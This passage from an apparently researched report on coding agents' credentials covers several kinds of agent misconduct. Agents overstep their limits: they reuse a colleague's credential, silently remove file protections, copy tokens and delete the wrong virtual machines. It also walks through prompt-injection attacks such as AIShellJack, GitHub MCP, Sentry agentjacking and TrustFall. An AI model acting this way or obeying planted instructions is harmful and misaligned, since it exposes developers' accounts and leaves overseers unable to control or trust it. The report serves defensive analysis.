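The same article gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so neither figure proves that developers are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

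The testers had less to lose than developers usually do, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default, and reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. A logged approval is therefore weak evidence that the developer read the command.

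### Why none of these counts measures excess authority

The published counts do not measure what a session could do or what its task needs. A count of secrets doesn't show what each one permits. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are inherently low-impact, such as tokens for a test environment, but one cloud administrator's key could be enough to delete a company's servers. A disk scan can also miss authority that a command can use without reading a secret, such as a key held in an SSH agent's memory. Anthropic's figures measure how much review an agent's actions receive, not how much authority the agent has.

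The access an agent needs for its task also changes from one session to the next, even when nothing on the machine does. Excess authority therefore has to be measured per session, but the available counts are of machines, skills, users and prompts.

Multiplying the average number of secrets by the share of users with broad allow rules doesn't solve the problem either, because the two figures come from different populations. Most machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 data were CI runners, where nobody answers prompts, while Anthropic's figure for allow rules comes from people using Claude Code at the command line.

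A direct count would start with a random sample of sessions and a record of each task. Researchers would then list every credential and stored login that each session's commands could use within its sandbox and other limits, including credentials that nobody intended the agent to have. Anthropic describes a session in which an agent got a login error and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens.

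For each credential, the researchers would then need to know which operations and resources the service permits. They would also have to trace any further credentials it gives access to. GitGuardian could test whether a stolen token still worked, but finding out what else it gave access to would have meant breaking into the victim's account.

Finally, the researchers would have to work out which permissions each task needed. A log of the agent's operations is a useful start, but it may include files the agent read or services it called unnecessarily. They could then rerun the task with some permissions removed to see whether it still succeeded.

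The necessary records are usually split between organisations. The agent's vendor may have the tool calls and permission settings, the cloud provider has the access policies, and the employer is best placed to say what the work required. An employer could combine this information for its own developers and authorise the tests, but the result would describe only that company.

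## Controlled experiments on planted instructions and on agents that take too much authority

Researchers run agents in test environments to study how often an agent would misuse its credentials, which is hard to predict from the number it can reach. In some experiments, they plant an instruction in a file and log whether the agent follows it. In others, there is no attacker, and they log whether the agent takes more authority than the user gave it when a task gets difficult.

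### AIShellJack

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested the coding editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a framework they call AIShellJack. They planted instructions in rule files, which tell an agent what coding conventions to follow. Developers often download these files from public collections, and the collection Liu and colleagues used had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub.

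Liu and colleagues wrote 314 payloads, each instructing the agent to carry out one malicious action. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers took the actions from a library of tests that companies run to check their security monitoring, and rewrote the descriptions to remove words such as "adversary" and "steal". Most payloads described a result, such as a new user account, and left the agent to work out the command.

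In each test, the framework opened one of five open-source projects containing a poisoned rule file and asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules. It then logged the agent's commands for up to three minutes. Both editors had automatic approval on and no list of forbidden commands, so the agent could run commands without asking a developer first.

Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the payloads, depending on the project. The researchers also compared editors and models on one of the projects, a TypeScript search tool:

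| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor but better in Copilot, so the software around the model made a large difference. The experiment doesn't show which part of that software was responsible.

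In Cursor's automatic mode, the 39 payloads that tried to obtain credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time on average across the five projects. Payloads that tried to send data out succeeded 55.6% of the time, but there were only nine of them, and between two and seven worked, depending on the project.

A low overall success rate for attacks could mask a high rate for those that seek credentials. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most payloads but carried out 11 of the 14 that searched for carelessly stored credentials, including three of the four that looked for private keys. These requests may have succeeded so often because searching files is a routine part of programming.

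The agents also adapted their searches. When a payload contained a request for Amazon cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home folders and listed the contents of the folder where Amazon's tools store credentials. An attacker using an agent therefore does not need to know where a particular developer stores keys.

### What the success rates leave out

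Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if it did not complete the intended action. Two of them checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic classification was right in 99.1% of cases and that 89.6% of the successful attacks completed the intended action. If that share held for Cursor's worst project, about 75% of attacks there would have completed it.

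Some completed actions did no damage. One payload had the agent overwrite the file that lists which SSH keys can log in to the machine, but with the same contents. This showed that the agent could and would change the file, and an attacker would have added a key.

The researchers ran each test only once. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the results for single payloads and small categories are unreliable. The overall rates are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of payloads.

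The wording of the payloads mattered far more. A follow-up test used 20 payloads. With the standard wording, which made the instruction sound compulsory and gave an innocent-sounding reason for it, 15 succeeded. None succeeded when the compulsory wording was removed, 17 succeeded when only the reason was removed, and one succeeded with almost no framing. Changing the developer's request had much less effect, with between 15 and 19 successes across five requests.

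The headline figure of 84% applies to one wording of the attack, tested against editors from mid-2025. The failures with weaker wordings aren't very reassuring, because an attacker can choose the wording that works. But that wording may stop working once vendors train their models against it.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent wrote the malicious commands into a source file. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting file contained them. A developer who later ran the program would execute those commands with their own authority, regardless of what approvals the agent needed. The 88.2% counts files that contained the commands, not attacks that ran to completion.

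A later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), repeats the range of 41% to 84% and attributes the weakness to an architecture that doesn't separate the developer's instructions from untrusted text. However, newer models have much lower rates, which suggests that model developers can reduce the problem a good deal without changing the architecture.

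### Rates for newer models

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards now include attack success rates for prompt injection. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) relays those for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

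| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
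| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the planted text in response to earlier failures. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate in coding, presumably because Anthropic tested it with stronger attacks. Rates from different cards are therefore hard to compare, even for coding.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable with Opus 4.8 and another earlier model in its vulnerability to attacks on agents, although the drop from 2.09% to 0.41% looks like a fivefold improvement. The results for Opus 4.6 also show how much the setting matters. A coding agent that operates a browser or a desktop application faces the risks of a graphical interface as well as those of the command line.

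OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports robustness scores, with 1 as the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scores 1.000 against known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Against stronger attacks through search results and function calls, it scores 0.910, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. Neither test is specific to coding.

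Known attacks are easier to train against than new ones. In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to discover new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks through tools and outside content, the usual routes into a coding agent, succeeded more often than direct attacks in a chat, which rarely succeeded.

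The 84% and 0.41% figures, a year apart, come from different kinds of tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much coding agents improved. AIShellJack measured complete products with automatic approval on, while the AI companies test their own models in environments they set up, with different attacks. Rerunning the 314 payloads on current editors would allow a direct comparison of old and new versions. Even so, models from 2026 resist planted instructions much better than the AIShellJack figures suggest.

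### Why a low rate still matters

An agent may read thousands of pages, files and tool outputs in a year. If each exposure to a planted instruction has a probability p of succeeding, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 200, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With p = 0.41% and the same n, it gives about 56%. An exposure means reading a planted instruction about as strong as those in the test, so an ordinary web page doesn't count. The published rates don't measure how often developers' agents encounter such instructions, and many agents may go a whole year without encountering one.

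Real exposures are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The model is evidently more vulnerable to some attacks or in some situations than others, so repeating a failed attempt raises the chance of success less than the formula suggests.

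As an extreme case, suppose 200 developers' agents all read the same poisoned page and respond identically. With a success rate of 1%, the chance that any agent follows the instruction is 1%, compared with 87% if the agents responded independently. The expected number of hijacked sessions is two in both cases, but the company with identical agents is compromised less often and has all 200 sessions hijacked when it is.

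Dependence between attempts can also make the formula underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns which attempts failed can improve the wording, and in the AIShellJack follow-up a change of wording raised successes from 0 to 17 out of 20. When attempts improve this way, the success rate of the first few will understate the risk from the rest. One success can also lead to others, for instance if the hijacked agent writes the instruction into a file that later sessions load.

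### A colleague's credential

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) looked for this in three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra (a cheaper relative of GPT-5.6 Sol) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Capable models sometimes detect an artificial test and behave differently. To make that less likely, Lim and Neo started from 100 real Claude Code sessions in a public dataset. They cut each session at a natural break and had the tested model continue from there for at most three exchanges. Another model simulated the user and the output of every tool call.

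The method seems to have worked reasonably well. A judge model mistook the continued session for the real one in 42% of comparisons and picked the original in 43%. No tested model wrote outright that it was in a test, though five of the 900 transcripts contained some hint of suspicion.

The 900 audits cover three scenarios. In the first, which accounts for 300 audits, the user asks the agent to push its code and open a pull request. GitHub rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one that belongs to a named colleague. Nobody tells the agent about the file or gives it permission to use the colleague's credential.

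Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. The difference between the models is uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2% to 5% for one case in 100 and 3% to 12% for six.

These rates include runs in which the agent had no chance to use the credential, because Lim and Neo found that some agents never ran a command that would have revealed it. The share that used it must be higher among agents that did see it.

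In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, then switched to the colleague's account and opened the pull request. The simulated user objected that the work now appeared under the colleague's name and asked whether the agent could close the request. The agent closed it, using the colleague's account again. A real GitHub log would have attributed both actions to the colleague, who had taken no part in the session.

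Agents overstepped much more often when the obstacle was a read-only file. The user asked for a change that required editing the file, and the system refused the edit. The models worked around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, with GPT-5.6 Terra at the top of the range. In one session, Terra found a setting that somebody had evidently applied to protect the file, removed it, edited the file and never mentioned this to the user.

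Marking a file read-only does little to stop an agent that runs as the file's owner, because the owner can normally remove the restriction. The agents may also have assumed that the developer had forgotten the file was locked, and a developer who had forgotten would often want the agent to unlock it.

Lim and Neo tested that interpretation by repeating the scenario with an explicit project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer bypassed the protection in any session. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then tried several ways around it.

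In the third scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits affected only comments or documentation.

Most sessions across the three scenarios were harmless. A judge model scored each session from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its instructions, and about 70% received a 1. The judge, the simulated user and one of the tested models came from the same model family, which could have biased the comparison. But a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all ten of the credential cases that Lim and Neo checked.

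### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

When a user has authorised several tools, the agent sometimes picks one with more authority than the task needs. Asked about a calendar appointment, for example, it might use a tool that can also open emails and files when one that reads only the calendar would be enough.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent chooses among three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes return temporary faults, such as a connection error. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool while it still has a sufficient low-privilege tool to try.

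Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The overall rates below are weighted averages of the study's results for five types of risk.

| Model | All 544 scenarios | Coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 25.4% |
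| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 6.0% |

The two models with the highest rates are small ones that people can run on their own hardware. Several of the others now have successors, so the table is more useful for showing how much models vary than for choosing one today. Claude 4.6 Sonnet has the lowest rate in the table, but its rate in coding is more than twice its overall rate.

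Failed calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, so retrying or using the remaining low-privilege tool would have been more careful, although a person who had seen two tools fail might reasonably try a third that looked more robust.

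Yang and colleagues then tried to change the behaviour. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not carry over to their choice of tools. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A second model also became much less harmful, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a malicious request is evidently a different skill from choosing the tool with the least privilege needed for a legitimate one.

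Telling the models to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before escalating helped somewhat, but less so once tools began to fail, which is when the models escalated most. Training on examples of the desired behaviour worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios but followed the same design, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

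Agents were authorised to use every tool in this study, so choosing a broad one broke no rule. The simplest remedy may be to leave broad tools out of sessions that don't need them, which would also work with the models that respond poorly to instructions.

### OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 Sol

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to get because outside researchers can't see companies' sessions. OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of coding agents and has published summaries of three cases involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

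In one case, a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a pipeline running. When an object-tracking job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud, the model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. OpenAI says the user had not authorised the model to find credentials or move them between machines.

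The summary doesn't mention any theft or lasting damage. But copying the tokens put them on a second computer, where other users or programs might be able to read them, even after the job ended. The cached tokens may also have permitted much more than the task required, which was access to some cloud files from one machine.

In another case, the user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. No attacker was involved in either case.

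OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor by having both continue the same internal coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then rated how serious any misbehaviour was. GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than its predecessor did. Examples of such actions include deleting cloud data without approval and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

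It attributes much of the misbehaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything the user has not clearly prohibited as permitted. System prompts that emphasise persistence can strengthen this behaviour. It suspects that the increase comes partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use heavily, so the comparison may not predict how often the model oversteps for outside customers.

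In a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to attack only a simulated network, according to OpenAI. While looking for a way in, it reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. The institute says one possible cause is that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. The token was not among the session's starting credentials, but it was part of the session's authority because the agent could reach it.

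### Holding the attack fixed and changing the authority

These studies measure how often agents take wrong actions. None of them directly tests the effect of standing authority, which would require keeping the attack the same while varying the agent's authority. In AIShellJack, every session had the maximum permissions. The continuation audits made the same kind of colleague's credential accessible each time, and Yang and colleagues always provided all six tools.

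A direct test would run the same model on the same task with the same planted instruction, varying only the credentials between sessions. Researchers would record what the agent attempted and what it managed to read, change or delete. Part of the result is certain beforehand, because no agent can exceed the authority available to it.

How agents respond to the restrictions is uncertain. GPT-5.2 turned to more powerful tools after failures, and some agents in the continuation audits used a colleague's credential after GitHub had rejected their own. An agent with a narrow token might likewise look for a broader one. An experiment would therefore need to control every credential the session can reach, not just the one it starts with.

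## Researchers' demonstrations against products in use

Security researchers also attack the products developers use and publish what a hijacked session could reach. Like the laboratory experiments, these demonstrations rarely compare a broad credential with a narrow one. But each traces an attack to its result, so a reader can work out which permission the damage depended on.

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how often real attackers try it or how often they would succeed. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attempts. Most of the firms behind these demonstrations sell security products for AI agents, so they benefit when the danger looks large.

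### Text that anyone can post

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through this server on a user with one public repository and several private ones. An outsider can't open the private repositories but can file an issue (a bug report or request) in the public one.

The researchers filed an issue containing an instruction and then, acting as the user, asked Claude Desktop to look through the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and copied some of what it found into a pull request on the public repository. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop is a general assistant, but Invariant Labs says the same attack affects any agent that uses the server.

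The agent could read the private repositories because the server worked on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Reading the issues in one public repository did not require access to the private ones. If the connection had covered only the public repository, the model could have followed the same instruction and found nothing private to leak. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* made much the same objection, pointing out that GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen repositories.

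In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the finding, Willison identifies three ingredients of the attack: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Here one MCP server supplied all three, though developers might expect to create that combination only by connecting several tools.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would prevent the attack, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Users who keep the prompts might still miss the attack. Most testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through, and a request to read one of the user's own repositories looks far more innocent.

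Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting AI agents, used error reports instead of issues. Sentry is a service that collects reports of crashes and other faults from running software. Websites send these reports with a key that only permits sending reports. Sentry designed the key to be public, so anyone can use it to submit a false report.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a false Sentry error report to run software under a developer's account. When the developer asks a coding agent to investigate Sentry errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. The report presents the attacker's instruction as Sentry's own advice on fixing the fault. The agent follows it and runs the attacker's software, which can reach the developer's cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Git credentials.

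The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations and had an 85% success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* also reports over 100 real-world targets, and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents. In its own summary, Tenet instead says that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. An 85% success rate would mean about 85 successful attacks if 100 is the number of targets, or at least 118 attempts if it is the number of successes.

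Tenet's tests are unusually strong evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory, because Tenet confirmed that agents at other organisations, including a Fortune 500 company, ran its code. They are weaker evidence about theft, since Tenet collected limited metadata and did not steal secrets, according to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. The tests show that credentials were within reach, and the rest of the harm is inferred from what those credentials permit.

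Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a public key that would let an attacker submit false reports. An attack succeeds only if a developer has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to work on the errors, and the count doesn't show how many of the organisations have such a developer. The 85% presumably leaves out false reports that no agent read, so multiplying it by 2,388 would not give the number of organisations that attackers could compromise.

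An 85% success rate is far higher than the rates of a few per cent or less that AI companies report for recent models. This may be partly because the developer had asked the agent to fix the errors, so following what looked like Sentry's advice was part of its task. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

### Projects that a developer clones

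Developers often clone unfamiliar projects to try them out, which gives attackers another way in. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a test by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in which Claude Code had to get a newly cloned project running. The software stopped with an error message that recommended a setup command, and Claude Code ran it. The command started a script that fetched further instructions from outside the repository and carried them out.

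The attacker got a remote shell (a connection for typing commands on another machine) that ran as the developer's user. The attacker could then read every key and token in the session's environment variables. They could also install something to keep access after the shell closed, so the developer's standing authority would remain exposed long after Claude Code had finished.

The repository in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration contained a script that ran whatever an outside source returned. The harmful commands were elsewhere, but a reviewer could object to the script without knowing what would come back. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in stressing that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would catch the attack. Claude Code seems to have checked only the setup command, not the script it ran. A developer approving each command would have seen the same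 harmless-looking request.

The researchers recommend that agents show everything a setup command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts fetch. This would help, but an attacker can still change the fetched part after someone has checked it. Their post includes no success rate or reply from Anthropic.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes an attack in which the model has no role, unlike 0DIN's test, where the model had to request the setup command. A project can include settings that make the harness start MCP servers and, in Claude Code, settings that approve those servers in advance. When a developer opens the folder, Claude Code displays a trust prompt with "yes" already selected. If the developer presses Enter, the servers start as ordinary programs with the developer's full permissions, before the model has requested anything.

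Adversa AI published a harmless version that opens the calculator. It also found that Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI start a project's MCP servers after the same single keypress. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name before the developer agrees, and Cursor's tool gives a general warning about MCP servers. In the versions tested, Claude Code and Copilot CLI showed neither the list nor the warning.

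### The same project on a CI runner

On a laptop, TrustFall requires a developer to open the malicious project and press a key, and it then has that developer's access. On a CI runner, it requires no keypress. Anthropic's GitHub Action, a packaged step that runs Claude Code on GitHub's machines, never shows the trust question because there is no terminal to show it in. The Action also enables a project's MCP servers automatically, so a malicious server starts as soon as the runner processes a branch that contains it.

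The rule that denies unapproved actions in unattended sessions presumably wouldn't help, because it applies to actions the model attempts, and the server is already running before the model attempts any.

The runner may hold deployment keys and the signing certificates that a company uses to prove that software is its own. An attacker who obtains a deployment key may be able to change the live service without compromising any employee's computer.

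Adversa AI tested this on a repository it owned. The runner sent its environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted, to an address they had chosen. The test showed that a malicious server can read whatever the runner has been given. An outsider could reach stored secrets only if the team had replaced GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger with the more permissive one, or if the outsider had an account that could create branches in the repository.

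SecurityWeek's report on TrustFall includes the advice to run agents only on the main branch after a merge. That keeps unreviewed changes away from the secrets, but it also prevents agents on a runner from reviewing pull requests before they are merged, which is one of their most popular uses.

An attacker may not need to submit a branch. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as used in their vendors' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, an instruction in a GitHub issue could let an attacker run code on the runner, read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. The researchers warned that other organisations could have the same weakness because the vendors distributed similar default configurations.

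GMO Flatt Security traces some of this authority to the token that Anthropic's GitHub Action uses by default. The company says the token belongs to the Claude app for GitHub, and it considers that app's default permissions powerful. The company's example is a workflow that looks for duplicate issues. A team can set up such a workflow without deciding how much the agent should be able to do, and the workflow processes text from anyone who can file an issue.

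### Which problems vendors agree to fix

Anthropic released several patches for the attack that used GitHub issues and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but declined to change anything in response to TrustFall. Under its threat model, a developer who answers "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to the project's whole configuration, so a server that starts afterwards is working as designed.

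Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws that boundary, but objects that developers can't tell from the question what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP settings could run code and offered to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. Adversa AI criticises the later wording, in which Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here". "Here" is misleading, because the server can read files anywhere in the developer's account. A developer might reasonably let a project's code access the files in its own folder but not their cloud keys.

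Anthropic has fixed several related flaws. According to Adversa AI, a fix in October 2025 stopped a project's MCP servers from starting before the trust question appeared, and another in March 2026 stopped a project from skipping the question. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a third flaw, from 2025, in which planted text could make the agent leak API keys without the user's approval. Anthropic apparently accepts responsibility when an action bypasses required consent, but considers the developer responsible once they have consented.

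In GhostApproval, which Wiz found, the approval box named one file while the action affected another, so even a developer who read the box carefully could approve the wrong change. Anthropic replied that this case was also outside its threat model. But consent is a weaker defence here than with TrustFall, because the developer agreed to change a different file.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet informed Sentry of the issue on 3 June 2026, and that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific string, but rewording the attack would presumably get past it. Tenet has since automated the rewording. SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which one AI session wrote attacks on another and used each refusal to find wording that the target would accept.

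Sentry has a reasonable case because it has to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers, and a false report can look exactly like a real one. GitHub is in a similar position with public issues. Invariant Labs found no flaw in GitHub's MCP server code and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching it. Both services could label text from outsiders more clearly, but Tenet's results suggest that agents may ignore the label.

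That leaves most of the work to the agent's vendor, which controls what the harness runs, and to the developer or employer, who decides what the session can access. Only the developer or employer can act without waiting for a vendor. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and also sells software that limits each session to one repository.

### Is this just untrusted code?

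NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a small program that used a malicious library written by the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems. When OpenAI's Codex built the program, the library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file containing its own instructions. The user had asked Codex to change a greeting, but Codex instead inserted a five-minute delay and opened a pull request that didn't mention it. OpenAI dismissed the finding, arguing that the attacker had gained little.

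According to Blockchain News, NVIDIA reported the attack in July 2025. OpenAI concluded that it "does not significantly elevate risk" beyond what compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs already allow, and NVIDIA considered that conclusion fair. In its post, NVIDIA also acknowledges that the library was already running the attacker's code.

OpenAI's argument fits this example well, since the library could have paused the program for five minutes without the agent. The agent mainly made the delay harder to notice and harder to remove. It put the delay into the project's own source code, under a description that matched the user's request. If a colleague merged the change, removing the library later would not remove the delay.

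The same argument applies to any program a developer installs, since it also runs with the developer's rights. Tenet says its contribution was to demonstrate how easily, and on what scale, attackers can hijack agents. It describes this as "not a novel exploit".

Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* argues that text planted in a database would do nothing without an agent, but that an agent could treat any text it reads as an instruction. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the attack replaced every email address in a customer table with text encrypted under the attacker's key.

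The demonstrations differ in how much they depend on the agent:

| Demonstration | What the outsider supplied | What led to the harm | Could it happen without an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | A public issue | The model followed the text | Only if the user copied the private data into public view |
| Sentry | A false error report and malicious software | The model followed the text and ran the software | Yes, if the developer followed the false advice |
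| 0DIN | A repository | The model ran the recommended setup command | Yes, if the developer ran it |
| TrustFall, laptop | A repository | The developer accepted the trust question | Yes, if the developer ran the project's code |
| TrustFall, CI runner | A branch of a repository | The harness started automatically | Yes, if the runner already builds or tests the branch |
| NVIDIA | A malicious library | The library ran, then the model followed its text | Largely, because the library could cause the delay itself |

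TrustFall and NVIDIA's finding give OpenAI's side the most support, because in both the attacker's program runs without any decision by the model. But TrustFall changes when a developer takes the risk. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the old habit of looking through an unfamiliar project before running it. Opening the project in an agent to have it inspected may now start the attacker's program.

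0DIN's test falls somewhere in between. Asking an agent to get a project running comes close to giving it permission to run the project's code, and a person in a hurry might well have typed the same command. But the developer never decided to run that command and had no occasion to look at the script.

The GitHub demonstration supports the other side most clearly, because the outsider supplied no program, so an antivirus scanner would have had nothing to find. The Sentry attack ended with conventional malicious software, but it began with text in a place where developers don't expect to find code. The attack on Anthropic's runners also began with text, in this case in an issue.

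Some security advice now treats written instructions like code. Hall and Engelbrecht tell developers to regard setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. Backslash Security, which reported an injection through an instruction file in the command-line version of Codex, recommends treating such files as executable when agents run unsupervised.

Another argument that these attacks are new is that an agent can adapt to the machine it is on, as Cursor did in the AIShellJack experiments when it narrowed its search for cloud keys. Of these product demonstrations, only the GitHub one offers much support for this argument. The attacker didn't have to name the private repositories in the issue, because the agent could look them up. In the Sentry, 0DIN and TrustFall attacks, the agent or its harness started a conventional program, which carried out the rest of the attack. Such a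 program can also search a disk, as the Shai-Hulud 2 malware did, but only in ways its author prepared.

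## Incidents in which agents or malware used developers' credentials

In the demonstrations, researchers chose the target and stopped short of serious damage. In two incidents in July and August 2025, attackers put instructions for coding agents into software that developers then installed. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although no attacker was involved. The companies and maintainers have published their own accounts of all three incidents, so readers can trace the harm to particular credentials.

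### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them.

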